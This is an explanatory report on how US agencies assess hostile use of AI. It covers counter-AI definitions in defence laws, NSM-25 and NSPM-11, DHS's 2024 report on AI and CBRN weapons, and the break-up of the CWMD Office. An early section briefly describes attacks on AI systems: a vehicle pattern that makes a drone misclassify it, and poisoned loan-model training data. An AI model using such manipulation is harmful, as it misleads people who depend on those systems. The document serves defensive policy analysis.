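# How governments assess the hostile use of AI: counter-AI groups, weapons offices and research centres

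## What counter-AI work is and who does it

Counter-AI has two meanings in security policy. The first is countering an adversary's use of AI, which involves working out how a hostile state, a terrorist or a criminal might use it to cause harm, and what would prevent that. The second is deceiving, stealing or disabling an AI system, and defending against such attacks. Most of the US offices that do this work are older than today's AI models. Congress and successive presidents created them to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, to protect power grids and computer networks, or to watch foreign armed forces. As AI models grew more capable, the government asked these offices to judge what an enemy could do with the models.

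### Two meanings of one term

In May 2023 a fake, AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The Russian state network RT passed it on, and stock prices fell. According to Law Street Media's *Questioning U.S. Readiness for Deepfake Attacks*, the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated but soon could get no further. Officials who work out how to detect such forgeries and who should respond to them are doing counter-AI work in the first sense.

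A former leader of the CIA's digital work gives a hypothetical example of the second sense in The Cipher Brief. A reconnaissance drone's software distinguishes friend from foe by appearance, and an enemy discovers that a certain pattern on a vehicle makes the drone classify it as civilian infrastructure. The enemy does not break into any system, and the software gives the wrong answer while running as its makers built it. The same writer also imagines a bank insider who tampers with a loan-approval system's training data, so that months later it rejects sound applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

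Congress has used the term in both senses, a year apart. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 (the yearly law that sets military policy) defines "counter-artificial intelligence" as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning how to manipulate it, in order to subvert its "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". This means making the system leak information, make errors or stop working. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes the text as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. The Artificial Intelligence Security Center is part of the National Security Agency (NSA) and writes guidance on countering such techniques.

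The act for fiscal year 2026 uses "counter-AI" in the other sense. In AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), Congress told a committee of senior Pentagon officials to study how adversaries might use advanced AI and to develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies to defend against such use". The section defines artificial intelligence but not counter-artificial intelligence, so readers have to infer the term's meaning from context.

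Officials can use the term "counter-AI" more loosely still. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Battle Looming Between AI and Counter-AI, Says Official* (2024), Jude Sunderbruch, then head of the department's Cyber Crime Center, predicts a contest between AI and counter-AI that will leave people asking what is true. He seems to be referring to forged media, but his use of the term could cover almost anything.

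In war the two meanings can overlap, because a force can counter its adversary's use of AI by attacking the AI itself. According to Defense One (2025), Chinese military analysts write about an enemy's AI as a set of targets. They urge planners to test how the enemy's algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide drone swarms and manoeuvre in ways the software has not been trained to predict.

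### Forged media and the breadth of the problem

Forged media is probably the kind of adversarial AI use that most people have encountered. A law of January 2021, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004* (2021), requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report to Congress on it within a year and then annually for five years. Each report must cover the technology behind forgeries, how foreign governments and their proxies use it or could use it, its use by private groups inside the United States, its dangers and benefits for individuals, methods of telling a forgery from a genuine recording, and technical countermeasures. The report must be unclassified, though the department may add a classified annex.

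On 10 January 2025, ten days before the change of administration, DHS released *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Edwards (2025), in *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*, gives the length as 99 pages and lists the eight headings under which the department set out its technical observations:

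- security and convenience
- mitigation by several means at once
- future threats
- software for AI
- hardware for AI, together with the race between countries
- intelligence on technology
- milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work)
- responses by the whole of government

Congress had asked about faked pictures, voices and text, but at least four of these headings go well beyond forgery to cover chips, rival states' research and systems much more capable than those of the time. An office that sets out to assess one hostile use of AI soon ends up assessing AI in general. Assessments of weapons and infrastructure broaden in the same way.

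Edwards expands on only one heading, mitigation. Under it, the DHS report calls for training people to recognise forgeries, automated tools that check the context of a picture, and further methods to keep forgeries from spreading. Law Street Media, which noticed how little press attention the report drew, instead picked out its statement that officials across the government need to define who does what if a foreign adversary launches an attack with generative AI in real time. Law Street Media took this to mean that the government had no plan. That is a fair reading, though a public report would not necessarily mention a classified plan.

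Analysts elsewhere in DHS took a calmer view. In the department's public threat assessment for 2025, which MeriTalk covered, they judged the models of 2024 and expected hackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their malware, their search for software flaws and their deception of victims.

### The offices, and the memorandum of October 2024

The fullest public account of which office judges which AI risk is the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). President Biden issued it on 24 October 2024, and it is no longer in force. Its annex, which remains classified, covers sensitive matters including "countering adversary use of AI". Most of the public text concerns the government's own use of AI, but one part divides the job of judging AI risks among departments, largely according to which weapons each was already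 responsible for.

| Office | Usual business | Task under NSM-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Commerce, through the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI is its successor) | Technical standards | Test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, for help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. Testing voluntary and unclassified |
| National Security Agency | Electronic intelligence; security of secret government networks | Test whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. Testing classified |
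| Department of Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | The nuclear arsenal and nuclear materials | Test models for nuclear and radiological risks |
| Department of Homeland Security | Threats to US territory | Advise whether chemical and biological tests are feasible, what the results mean and how to lower the risk |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordination of the intelligence agencies | List the points at which foreign actors could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain |
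| Department of State | Diplomacy, including arms control | Write a strategy for international norms on AI |

Specialists do this work within each department. At DHS, the experts on CBRN weapons worked in the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD Office) until Congress dispersed it through the 2026 spending act (Coyle, 2026, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*). The department's Science and Technology Directorate produced the paper on forged media. The State Department has a nonproliferation bureau, which tries to stop CBRN weapons from spreading, and the intelligence agencies have a National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center.

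The Pentagon divides counter-AI work between its policy staff and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. The 2026 act adds a much higher-ranking steering committee. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chairs it jointly with the deputy defense secretary, and its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and several undersecretaries. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority expires at the end of 2027.

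On 5 June 2026, nineteen months after President Biden issued NSM-25, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum provides for a classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, but the only public description of its subject is "sensitive national security issues". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those issues still include countering adversary use of AI.

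The emphasis of the public texts has changed. Biden's officials were much concerned with what an attacker might learn from an American model. NSPM-11 contains no instruction to test models for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. It instead requires the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the secretary of state to plan how to share the findings with allies. Defence, energy and intelligence officials, working through the NSA's centre, must help willing companies protect their models from theft, including malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. NSPM-11 does not forbid the earlier kind of testing, but it removes the President's deadlines for it and the duty to report the results to the White House every year.

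Commentators disagree about whether the new memorandum makes policy more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents it as a turn from governance first to adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers it together with an executive order of the same week and sees an administration growing more careful. The two use different starting points. The memorandum clearly puts more emphasis on speed than Biden's did, but it looks restrained compared with Trump's first months in office, when he ordered officials to end his predecessor's rules on advanced AI.

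### What an interagency working group can decide

Because so many departments work on the subject, they do much of their joint work in interagency working groups, where officials meet regularly to share what they know, draft papers and make recommendations. These groups seldom decide anything, since each department head keeps the powers and money that Congress gave the department. Serious disagreements go up to the committees of the National Security Council.

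Two groups under White House memorandum NSM-25 show how limited such groups' powers can be. One, on buying AI for defence and intelligence, had 210 days to send written recommendations to the council that oversees federal purchasing rules. The council would then "consider proposing" amendments. The other brought together the chief AI officers of eleven departments and agencies to "consider ways to harmonize" their policies. Outside the security field, an AI research group with 32 member agencies has met since 2018. According to NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, the group coordinates the agencies' work, gathers information from experts and reports on spending.

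Some groups publish their terms of reference. For example, NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter* is on a public website. A public search turns up no charter for a federal "Counter-AI Working Group", if such a group exists.

Secrecy is fairly typical of the field. Under NSM-25, the NSA's tests for cyber risks were classified, as were the planned tests for chemical and biological risks. The yearly findings on nuclear risk went to the President, with no requirement to publish them. Outsiders can study mostly the text of laws and orders, the unclassified versions of reports that Congress demanded, and research that an office paid for and let an outside body publish.

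### Federally funded research centres

The outside body is often a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which an independent organisation runs to do research that the US government cannot easily do itself. The most important one here is the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), which the research institute RAND runs for DHS.

The legal basis for the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC) is section 305 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which lets the secretary of homeland security, acting through the under secretary for science and technology, set up centres for independent analysis. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024) explains that RAND holds one overall contract with DHS and does the research under it as separate tasks. An office with a question agrees on a task with HSOAC, which then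 draws a team from RAND's research staff of about 1,000.

According to the report, DHS offices bought about $86 million of work in fiscal year 2023. The Federal Emergency Management Agency accounted for $37 million of it and the Science and Technology Directorate for $22 million. The CWMD Office, which later commissioned some of the AI work, spent about $5.7 million, or about 7% of the total.

A centre like this is useful to an office because the centre's analysts work with the department for years, so they learn how it operates and can look across divisions that rarely communicate. A small weapons office can also borrow AI specialists it could not keep on its own staff. And a finding carries more weight with Congress if it comes from outside the office that stands to gain funding from it. RAND promises to tell clients what they need to hear, even when it is unwelcome.

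The same facts also give reason for doubt. The client helps choose the question and pays for the study, and RAND hopes to work for that client again next year. Because studies require mutual consent, DHS can avoid an awkward subject by not asking about it. RAND promises to publish "whenever possible", but it may not be able to publish a study of terrorist weapons. HSOAC also advertises in its annual report that it helps DHS answer congressional inquiries and mandates. When Congress orders the department to assess a danger, the independent analysts may therefore be working for the party that owes the answer. None of this shows that any particular study is slanted, but a reader should find out who framed the question before putting much weight on the conclusion.

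### The parts of a risk assessment

Assessments consider much the same factors, whoever does them. Homeland security analysts commonly break a risk into three. The *threat* is the chance that someone attempts an attack, the *vulnerability* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the *consequence* is the harm if it does.

Suppose that a government payments office worries about criminals who clone a senior official's voice and telephone to order a transfer. (The office and all its figures are invented.) Analysts put the chance of an attempt in any one year at 20 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 30 per cent and the cost of a success at $5 million. The *likelihood* of a successful fraud is the first two figures multiplied together, 6 per cent a year. Multiplying that by the cost gives the expected loss:

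0.20 × 0.30 × $5 million = $300,000 a year

AI accounts for only part of this loss, since a gifted human mimic could make the same call. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools they already have. If a mimic would succeed 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss without AI would be $100,000 and the uplift would account for the other $200,000. The uplift may be even larger, because cheap software may tempt people who would never have hired a mimic. If the chance of an attempt without AI were only 10 per cent, the expected loss without AI would be $50,000, and AI would account for $250,000.

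*Confidence* is separate from likelihood. An analyst can hold the 6 per cent figure with high confidence because it is based on years of fraud records, or with low confidence because five people agreed on it in a meeting. The Biden administration required a similar disclosure in NSM-25, which told the Energy Department to attach a statement to its yearly findings on whether its test methods were adequate.

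Uncertainty compounds when estimates are multiplied. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attempt at 5 to 50 per cent, the chance of success at 10 to 60 per cent and the cost at $1 million to $10 million. None of these ranges is absurd, but multiplying the low figures gives an expected loss of $5,000 a year, while multiplying the high ones gives $3 million, six hundred times as much. The $300,000 estimate falls between the two, and an official who sees only that number cannot tell how uncertain it is.

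Better data would narrow those ranges. It would not cure the second problem, which is that the attacker responds. Suppose there is another payments office, where an attempt would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The analysts have assigned it a threat of zero, because criminals prefer the easier target. Now the first office begins to ring back every official who orders a transfer, and its vulnerability drops from 30 per cent to 5. On paper the expected loss falls to $50,000 a year, a saving of $250,000. Then the criminals hear about the new procedure and call the second office instead:

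0.20 × 0.25 × $5 million = $250,000 a year

The real saving is $50,000, a fifth of the figure the formula gave. The arithmetic was right each time, but it held the threat fixed while the defences changed. That is reasonable for earthquakes, which don't respond to building codes, but criminals look at the defences before choosing a target. An assessor therefore has to work out how the attacker would respond to every measure on the list. One common way is to use a red team, a group of people who play the attacker to find weaknesses.

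The figures for AI also go out of date because a measurement of uplift holds only for the model tested, and developers keep releasing stronger ones. NSM-25 was meant to allow for this by giving the Energy Department thirty days from the arrival of a new model to finish its first evaluation.

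## The 2024 Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN weapons, and what became of it

A year before he issued NSM-25, President Biden asked DHS in *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, how far AI could help someone develop a CBRN weapon. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the order required DHS to consult experts, identify the types of AI model that posed the greatest risks, and recommend regulation, oversight and safety evaluations. The order also required the Pentagon to commission a separate study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies.

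The secretary of homeland security, Alejandro Mayorkas, gave the job to the CWMD Office. It was not an obvious choice for a study of language models. The office supplied radiation detectors to cities, trained police officers, ran exercises and lent equipment to the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and other parts of the department. Its staff worked on what they called "left of boom", meaning everything that comes before an attack. But they knew CBRN weapons, and their head, Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, knew something about regulating technology. She had been a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at Disney, as she told the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024).

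The office finished its report in late April 2024. DHS announced it on 29 April, along with guidance for the owners of critical infrastructure, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024). At first the public could read only a fact sheet and what Barr (2024), in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, called selected excerpts. In a May interview for FedScoop's *DHS official*, Callahan said that the president's advisers had recommended publishing the whole report. The full 24-page report came out in June, on the 21st according to MeriTalk and on the 24th according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

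Nobody has given a fuller reason for the two-month gap, but the most likely one is procedural. Biden had ordered a report to the president, so the White House had a say in when anyone else could read it.

### An assessment by consultation

The office made its assessment mostly by talking to people. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that her staff had spoken to every major developer of large language models, as well as allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. MeriTalk reports that they also spoke to the Department of Energy and outside firms that evaluate models. The staff then shared their findings with the other federal departments, "pretty extensively and repeatedly" in Callahan's words, to check that they had the right view of the problem.

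Callahan describes no experiments, and the office does not seem to have given volunteers a task with and without an AI model, which is the usual way to measure uplift. Its assessment was qualitative, describing what could happen and in which direction the risk was moving. Neither Callahan nor the reporters who covered the document cite a probability, an estimate of casualties or a test score. Callahan called CBRN attacks "low probability, but high impact", but that is true with or without AI, so it doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk.

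Consulting developers was useful because they knew things about their own models that no outsider could have measured in six months, and some had already hired chemists and biologists to look for dangers. But the recommendations would also affect the developers' own conduct. Callahan found them "very supportive" and eager to do the right thing. That may well have been true, though companies have a reason to give that impression to a government that is deciding whether to regulate them.

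While the office's staff were writing the report, its legal authority was running out and Congress was deciding whether to let it close. This gave the office a reason to find a serious threat, and Callahan said openly that the report showed the office's "value proposition". However, she also said in several interviews that the work had left her less worried than before. She wanted the report to be "clear eyed and not alarmist".

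The president had asked about all four kinds of weapon, but the CWMD Office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. Callahan told FedScoop this was partly because much chemical and biological research is on the open internet, where AI developers had already collected it as training data, while nuclear research is often on closed or classified networks. The other reason was that the Department of Energy was preparing a classified report on nuclear threats, so the office left that subject to the department.

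### Findings and the evidence for them

The press picked up the finding that AI could lower the barriers to an attack. The office wrote, in a passage quoted by Bloomberg Government, that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks" through attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". Barr's headline in April left out the "may". Callahan's summary in July was much milder than the headline. She told the Washington AI Network that AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and that the office wanted standards in place before it did.

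The evidence the office had was mixed. According to Axios' *DHS*, the office's staff judged that public models could already help scientists design new molecules, and that this would let more people attempt such work. They also noted that some chemical and biological models failed often, produced fabricated output or had problems with the validity of their data. Callahan repeated a comparison circulating at the time, that ChatGPT was like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder and that later models might be more like a graduate student. The comparison is hard to test, and it omits what an attacker could have learned from a library, which is the baseline any measure of uplift needs.

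The assessment's comparison of the best models to undergraduates is now out of date. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI determined that its models were close to a "high" level of biological capability, which it defines as significantly increasing existing routes to severe harm. In August 2026 the journal Science published work in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer that month, reports both events. Scientists still disagree about how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

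The office's judgement about physical work has held up better. Callahan said an AI system could suggest a compound, but somebody still had to make it, which remained hard. She called this barrier the "digital to physical frontier" and put the risk of it weakening three to five years away, or 2027 to 2029 counting from 2024. In 2026, experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer still considered the barrier a major hurdle, though they thought automated laboratories could weaken it.

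The office's own example of how that might happen was the cloud laboratory, which carries out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*, the office warned that these services could let someone develop parts of a weapon without attracting notice, and it recommended closer oversight of access to them. The argument is plausible, since a customer who cannot build a laboratory could rent the use of one, but it concerns what the technology permits. Defense One mentions no case of anyone misusing a cloud laboratory, and no test of whether the operators would have caught a suspicious order.

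The finding about gaps in the law had firmer support, because anyone can check it against the law itself. The office wrote that "known limitations" in biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not. It also noted that the United States had no overarching legal framework for AI research and development. Export controls, foreign investment reviews, intellectual property law and privacy law each covered part of the problem, and different agencies enforced them.

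Callahan saw an advantage in that patchwork, since it let the government approach a problem from several directions. But when Nover asked her, in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, whether existing laws were enough, she said it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards among them. Congress let those standards, which were security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals, lapse in 2023. The gap in chemical security may widen. AFCEA, an association for military and government communications specialists, reports that the administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 has no money for chemical security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which used to run those rules.

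The president had also asked how AI could help defenders. The office already used AI to refine the algorithms in its detectors. Its biosurveillance programme, which monitors for biological attacks and disease, also used AI to look for signs of an outbreak. Officials elsewhere were using AI to screen passengers and cargo. The office also hoped AI could help trace an attack to its source, monitor compliance with weapons treaties and, as CDO Magazine reports, design vaccines and protective equipment.

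### The recommendations and what followed

The recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson quoted by Defense One promised only that the office would explore how to implement them through existing coordination groups and efforts led by the White House. The spokesperson made a firmer commitment to adding AI to the office's regular threat and risk assessments. In July 2024 Callahan said her staff were working on an implementation plan. On 20 January 2025, seven months after publication, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report.

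*Evaluation before release.* The office wanted a standard framework for outsiders to evaluate and red-team AI models before companies released them. The government would help by writing test questions for models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* noted that it was unclear what this would involve. The government would also train evaluators to recognise CBRN threats, provided they passed background checks or got security clearances.

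Callahan wanted federal employees to give developers benchmarks and unclassified guidance, not to do the testing themselves. She expected the AI Safety Institute, which had just hired specialists in chemical and biological threats, to distribute both. Four months later NSM-25 went further and directed the institute to test frontier models itself. That instruction is also no longer in force, although the institute's successor still tests models. In 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that evaluation under the order remains largely voluntary, and that the order is mainly about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Outside evaluation probably got further than any other recommendation, but the part concerning chemical and biological weapons has lost its presidential backing.

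*Reporting after release.* Developers were to report hazards found once a model was in use, so that knowledge of them would build up over time. Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop names the body that was to collect these reports. Private briefings have since become a regular practice. In 2025, OpenAI briefed the Trump administration on its models' biological abilities and invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss biological defence. In 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it held further briefings with the White House and half a dozen agencies. Officials probably learn a good deal from these meetings, but the meetings depend on a company's willingness to hold them and leave no public record that could be used to compare models.

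*Safe harbour.* A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who report a problem, even one they helped to cause. Callahan told Nover that people who work in laboratories or sell supplies to them should speak up when something looks wrong, and that those who did, including a researcher who had created a new threat by accident, might then be protected from civil or criminal prosecution. Speaking up needs only a change of habits, but Callahan said the legal protection may need regulation. That would be up to Congress or regulators, and the office was not asking either for new rules. The proposal seems to have gone no further.

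*Sensitive scientific data.* The office asked for criteria for keeping the most dangerous chemical and biological data out of public databases that developers could use to train AI. Federal agencies were well placed to act because, as CSET points out, the government owns or helps fund many biological databases, including some of the largest. For subscription databases, Callahan proposed that publishers check who their customers are, much as banks do. She conceded that protecting data already on the internet would be "very hard".

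Restrictions on data can slow the spread of new knowledge, but they cannot remove knowledge from models already trained. They also hinder the scientists who use the same databases to develop medicines. Callahan would not say how the owners of the valuable databases had responded, only that people in general supported appropriate controls. There is no public sign that any agency has written the criteria.

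A related measure covers synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Many experts consider checks on buyers and their orders a basic part of the country's biological defences. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy meant to require companies to screen buyers. President Trump told officials to revise it by August 2025, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the revised version had still not appeared a year after that deadline. A White House official told the newspaper that the Biden policy was inadequate and technically limited and that the administration was strengthening it.

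The official's criticism has some merit. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that they had used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening systems missed, and had then worked to patch the gaps. A better policy than the 2024 one would have to keep up with such methods. But the criticism is a reason to replace the policy quickly, and in the meantime officials' doubts about it leave companies unsure what the government expects.

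The rest of the report built on voluntary pledges that several large technology companies, among them OpenAI and Palantir, made to the White House in 2023. They promised to attend to safety and security, including the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Callahan thought the pledges were sincere but too general. She based this view on her work in the early 2000s with companies that promised to regulate their own online advertising. The standards were loose and nobody enforced them, so each company applied them in its own way and the result was "a race to the bottom". This time she wanted the government to supply detailed standards while AI developers were still asking for them.

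Callahan's account of the advertising industry is a good argument for detailed standards, but it could equally be one for enforcement, which she left for later. She did mention that a company might face civil penalties for breaking its pledge. Mayorkas and Biden both thought regulation reacts too slowly to new threats, and the office would use existing law first, then ask Congress for new powers only if gaps remained.

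Companies still largely decide for themselves what precautions to take. Leading American developers block some questions about risky biology and reserve their more capable systems for trusted partners. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model after researchers complained that they were too strict. The change may have been sensible, but there was no public standard to check it against. Pledges to the White House also do not cover foreign developers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked comparable protections.

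The office also made smaller proposals. It wanted laboratories to consider naming an official to guard the step from digital design to physical experiment, agencies to agree on what to classify, and the White House to write AI into its biodefence plan and three earlier security memoranda. It also wanted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, protected against theft and leaks. This last proposal has fared best under the new administration. NSPM-11 also aims to prevent theft, though it focuses on foreign rivals, while the 2024 report focused on weapons.

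Most of the plan, then, relied on company promises and presidential documents. It could start quickly, but the next president could drop it without asking Congress. The original order had invited recommendations for regulation, and the office made none. Congress might well have ignored any it made, but a statute would have outlasted the administration.

### The long decline of the CWMD Office

By the time Trump revoked the order, the office was already in trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. The first Trump administration had created it in 2018 by combining two existing offices. Within about a year, the Los Angeles Times reported, after speaking to more than 30 current and former employees and contractors, that DHS had quietly dismantled or cut back several programmes for detecting and preventing terrorism. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate homeland security committees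 wrote to the department to ask why. They warned that the office "may be struggling with its mission", according to HSToday's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*. Judging by the posts the signatories held, the letter dates from Trump's first term, so it shows how early the doubts began but has no other bearing on the later break-up.

The law that set up the office authorized it only until 2023. The House voted unanimously to renew it that year, but Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal in the Senate, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. Federal News Network's *DHS to offer 'lifeboat' reassignments to employees in expiring CWMD office* describes how DHS prepared to offer the office's employees other posts so they could stay in government if it closed. Congress then postponed the closure without settling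 the office's future.

In March 2024, a month before the AI report was ready, a House subcommittee held a hearing to review the office, where Callahan (2024) described its work in *Securing our Nation from WMDs*. The same month, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the office's Securing the Cities programme, which helps large cities detect nuclear and radiological material. The GAO found that the office had improved its contacts with the cities but had not clearly told them what performance it expected.

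In April 2025, less than three months into the second Trump administration, Talking Points Memo reported that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, was about to close the office. It then had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. The site said the office was targeted because it lacked a proper legal renewal, which made it easy to close. A few days later, the site heard that officials were hesitating.

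At the end of May the administration instead used its budget request to propose cutting the CWMD Office from $409 million and 286 positions to nothing in fiscal year 2026 and sharing out its work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request* (2025). Since 2007 the yearly spending acts have barred DHS from using its general power to reorganise itself unless Congress agrees, so the administration asked for an exception that would let it dismantle the office completely.

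Congress granted the exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) reports that the administration proposed dismantling the office, "and Congress agreed". *Public Law 119–86* (2026), which took effect on 30 April 2026, contains no appropriation for the office and gives force to an explanatory statement on how DHS is to divide the money. That statement, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, transfers the office's functions one by one.

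Congress, however, changed the administration's plan. The table compares the administration's request with what Congress enacted, adding up the separate items for each part of the department.

| Part of DHS | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 | Main work received under the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | $61 million | $57 million | CBRN risk assessment, planning of detection, biosurveillance centre |
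| CISA | $238 million | None | None |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | None | $217 million | Training, Securing the Cities, support for biological detection |
| Science and Technology Directorate | None | $54 million | Research on detection and forensics |
| Coast Guard | $65 million | $2 million | Detectors |
| Customs and Border Protection | $4 million | $42 million | Radiation scanners at ports and crossings |
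| Transportation Security Administration and Secret Service | Under $4 million | $3 million | Detectors |

The enacted sums total about $375 million, roughly 8 per cent less than the office received the year before. Local programmes went to FEMA rather than CISA, which the administration was shrinking. Most of the research money that the administration had planned to give the Coast Guard went to the department's scientists instead.

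### The arguments over dispersal

The best case for breaking up the office is that it separated responsibility for equipment from the people who used it. Customs officers operate the radiation scanners at ports, so their agency should buy and maintain them. Coyle, who follows chemical security legislation, makes this point and adds that FEMA already runs much of the department's training. The auditors' complaint about Securing the Cities helps the case a little, since an agency with closer ties to local government might explain itself better. For two years, the office's staff had also not known whether it would exist the following year, which makes it hard to keep specialists. Moving the work into permanent agencies ended that uncertainty.

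Callahan argued against closing the office in *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill while the closure was still a rumour. She wrote that the office cost less than 1 per cent of the DHS budget and that no state could prepare alone for an attack so rare and destructive. Much of the office's value, she said, was in the relationships it built. In Seattle, public health and public safety officials met regularly only through the committees that oversaw the office's air-monitoring programme, and she credited that group with the country's first detection of COVID-19. At the Indianapolis 500 motor race, she had seen trained teams arrive from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida. She worried that cities hosting the 2026 football World Cup would lose this help with little time to replace it.

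Callahan's examples show that coordination is useful, but not quite that it needs a separate office, since FEMA could in principle convene the same committees and call in the same teams. She was also defending an institution she had led. Her article mentions AI in one sentence, which says her staff had studied how it could "eventually" make such weapons easier to develop.

The arguments for dispersal are weaker for the function that sentence describes. A radiation scanner has an obvious owner, but an assessment of how AI might change CBRN threats needs chemists, biologists, people who understand the models, and someone senior enough to get answers from other departments and from companies. Under Callahan, one office had these people, or at least had the standing to bring them together. Coyle, who approves of several of the transfers, expects the work to lose influence within DHS because a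 civil service coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary. He wants Congress to rewrite the statute, which still describes the old office, and to hold hearings on how the reorganisation is going.

Members of Congress seem to have seen the danger. Their explanatory statement directed the secretary to appoint a single senior coordinator for the whole department and to brief the appropriations committees within 90 days, by late July 2026, on how the department would keep the office's former work from getting worse.

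### Cuts to biodefence staff

The break-up was one of several losses of expertise. At the end of Biden's term the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, former officials told the Washington Post for the August 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. They coordinated the many agencies that deal with biological hazards and advised senior officials. The team shrank rapidly once Trump returned, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The small group that filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little background in the field.

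The administration also emptied the White House's pandemic preparedness office and closed the health security unit of the National Security Council. A reorganisation broke up parts of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats. Outside the biological field, the administration removed more than 1,300 people from counterterrorism work at DHS, according to a July 2026 report by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026). The report's count deserves more weight than its language, which is openly hostile to the administration and includes words such as "gutted" and "eviscerated".

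By August 2026 the White House was partly reversing course. It had revived the pandemic office when Ebola spread in Africa that spring, and it was working with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official to start an initiative on biological risks from AI. The administration had also begun to accept the sort of government oversight of AI it had earlier rejected, mostly because models released that spring could break into computer networks.

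The White House told the Post that its commitment to addressing biological risks from AI was "clear and ongoing" and did not answer questions about staffing. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He lost his own office to those cuts, but other former officials, including three who had served both presidents, gave much the same account of the staffing.

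### Who now assesses the threat

Within DHS, the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans at headquarters now assesses CBRN risks. The explanatory statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's text adds explosives to these threats and gives the office $33 million, which also has to cover planning for weapons detection. That is about 9 per cent of the money Congress divided up. The statement does not mention AI in connection with these threats, but one paragraph elsewhere requests a briefing on how the department itself uses AI.

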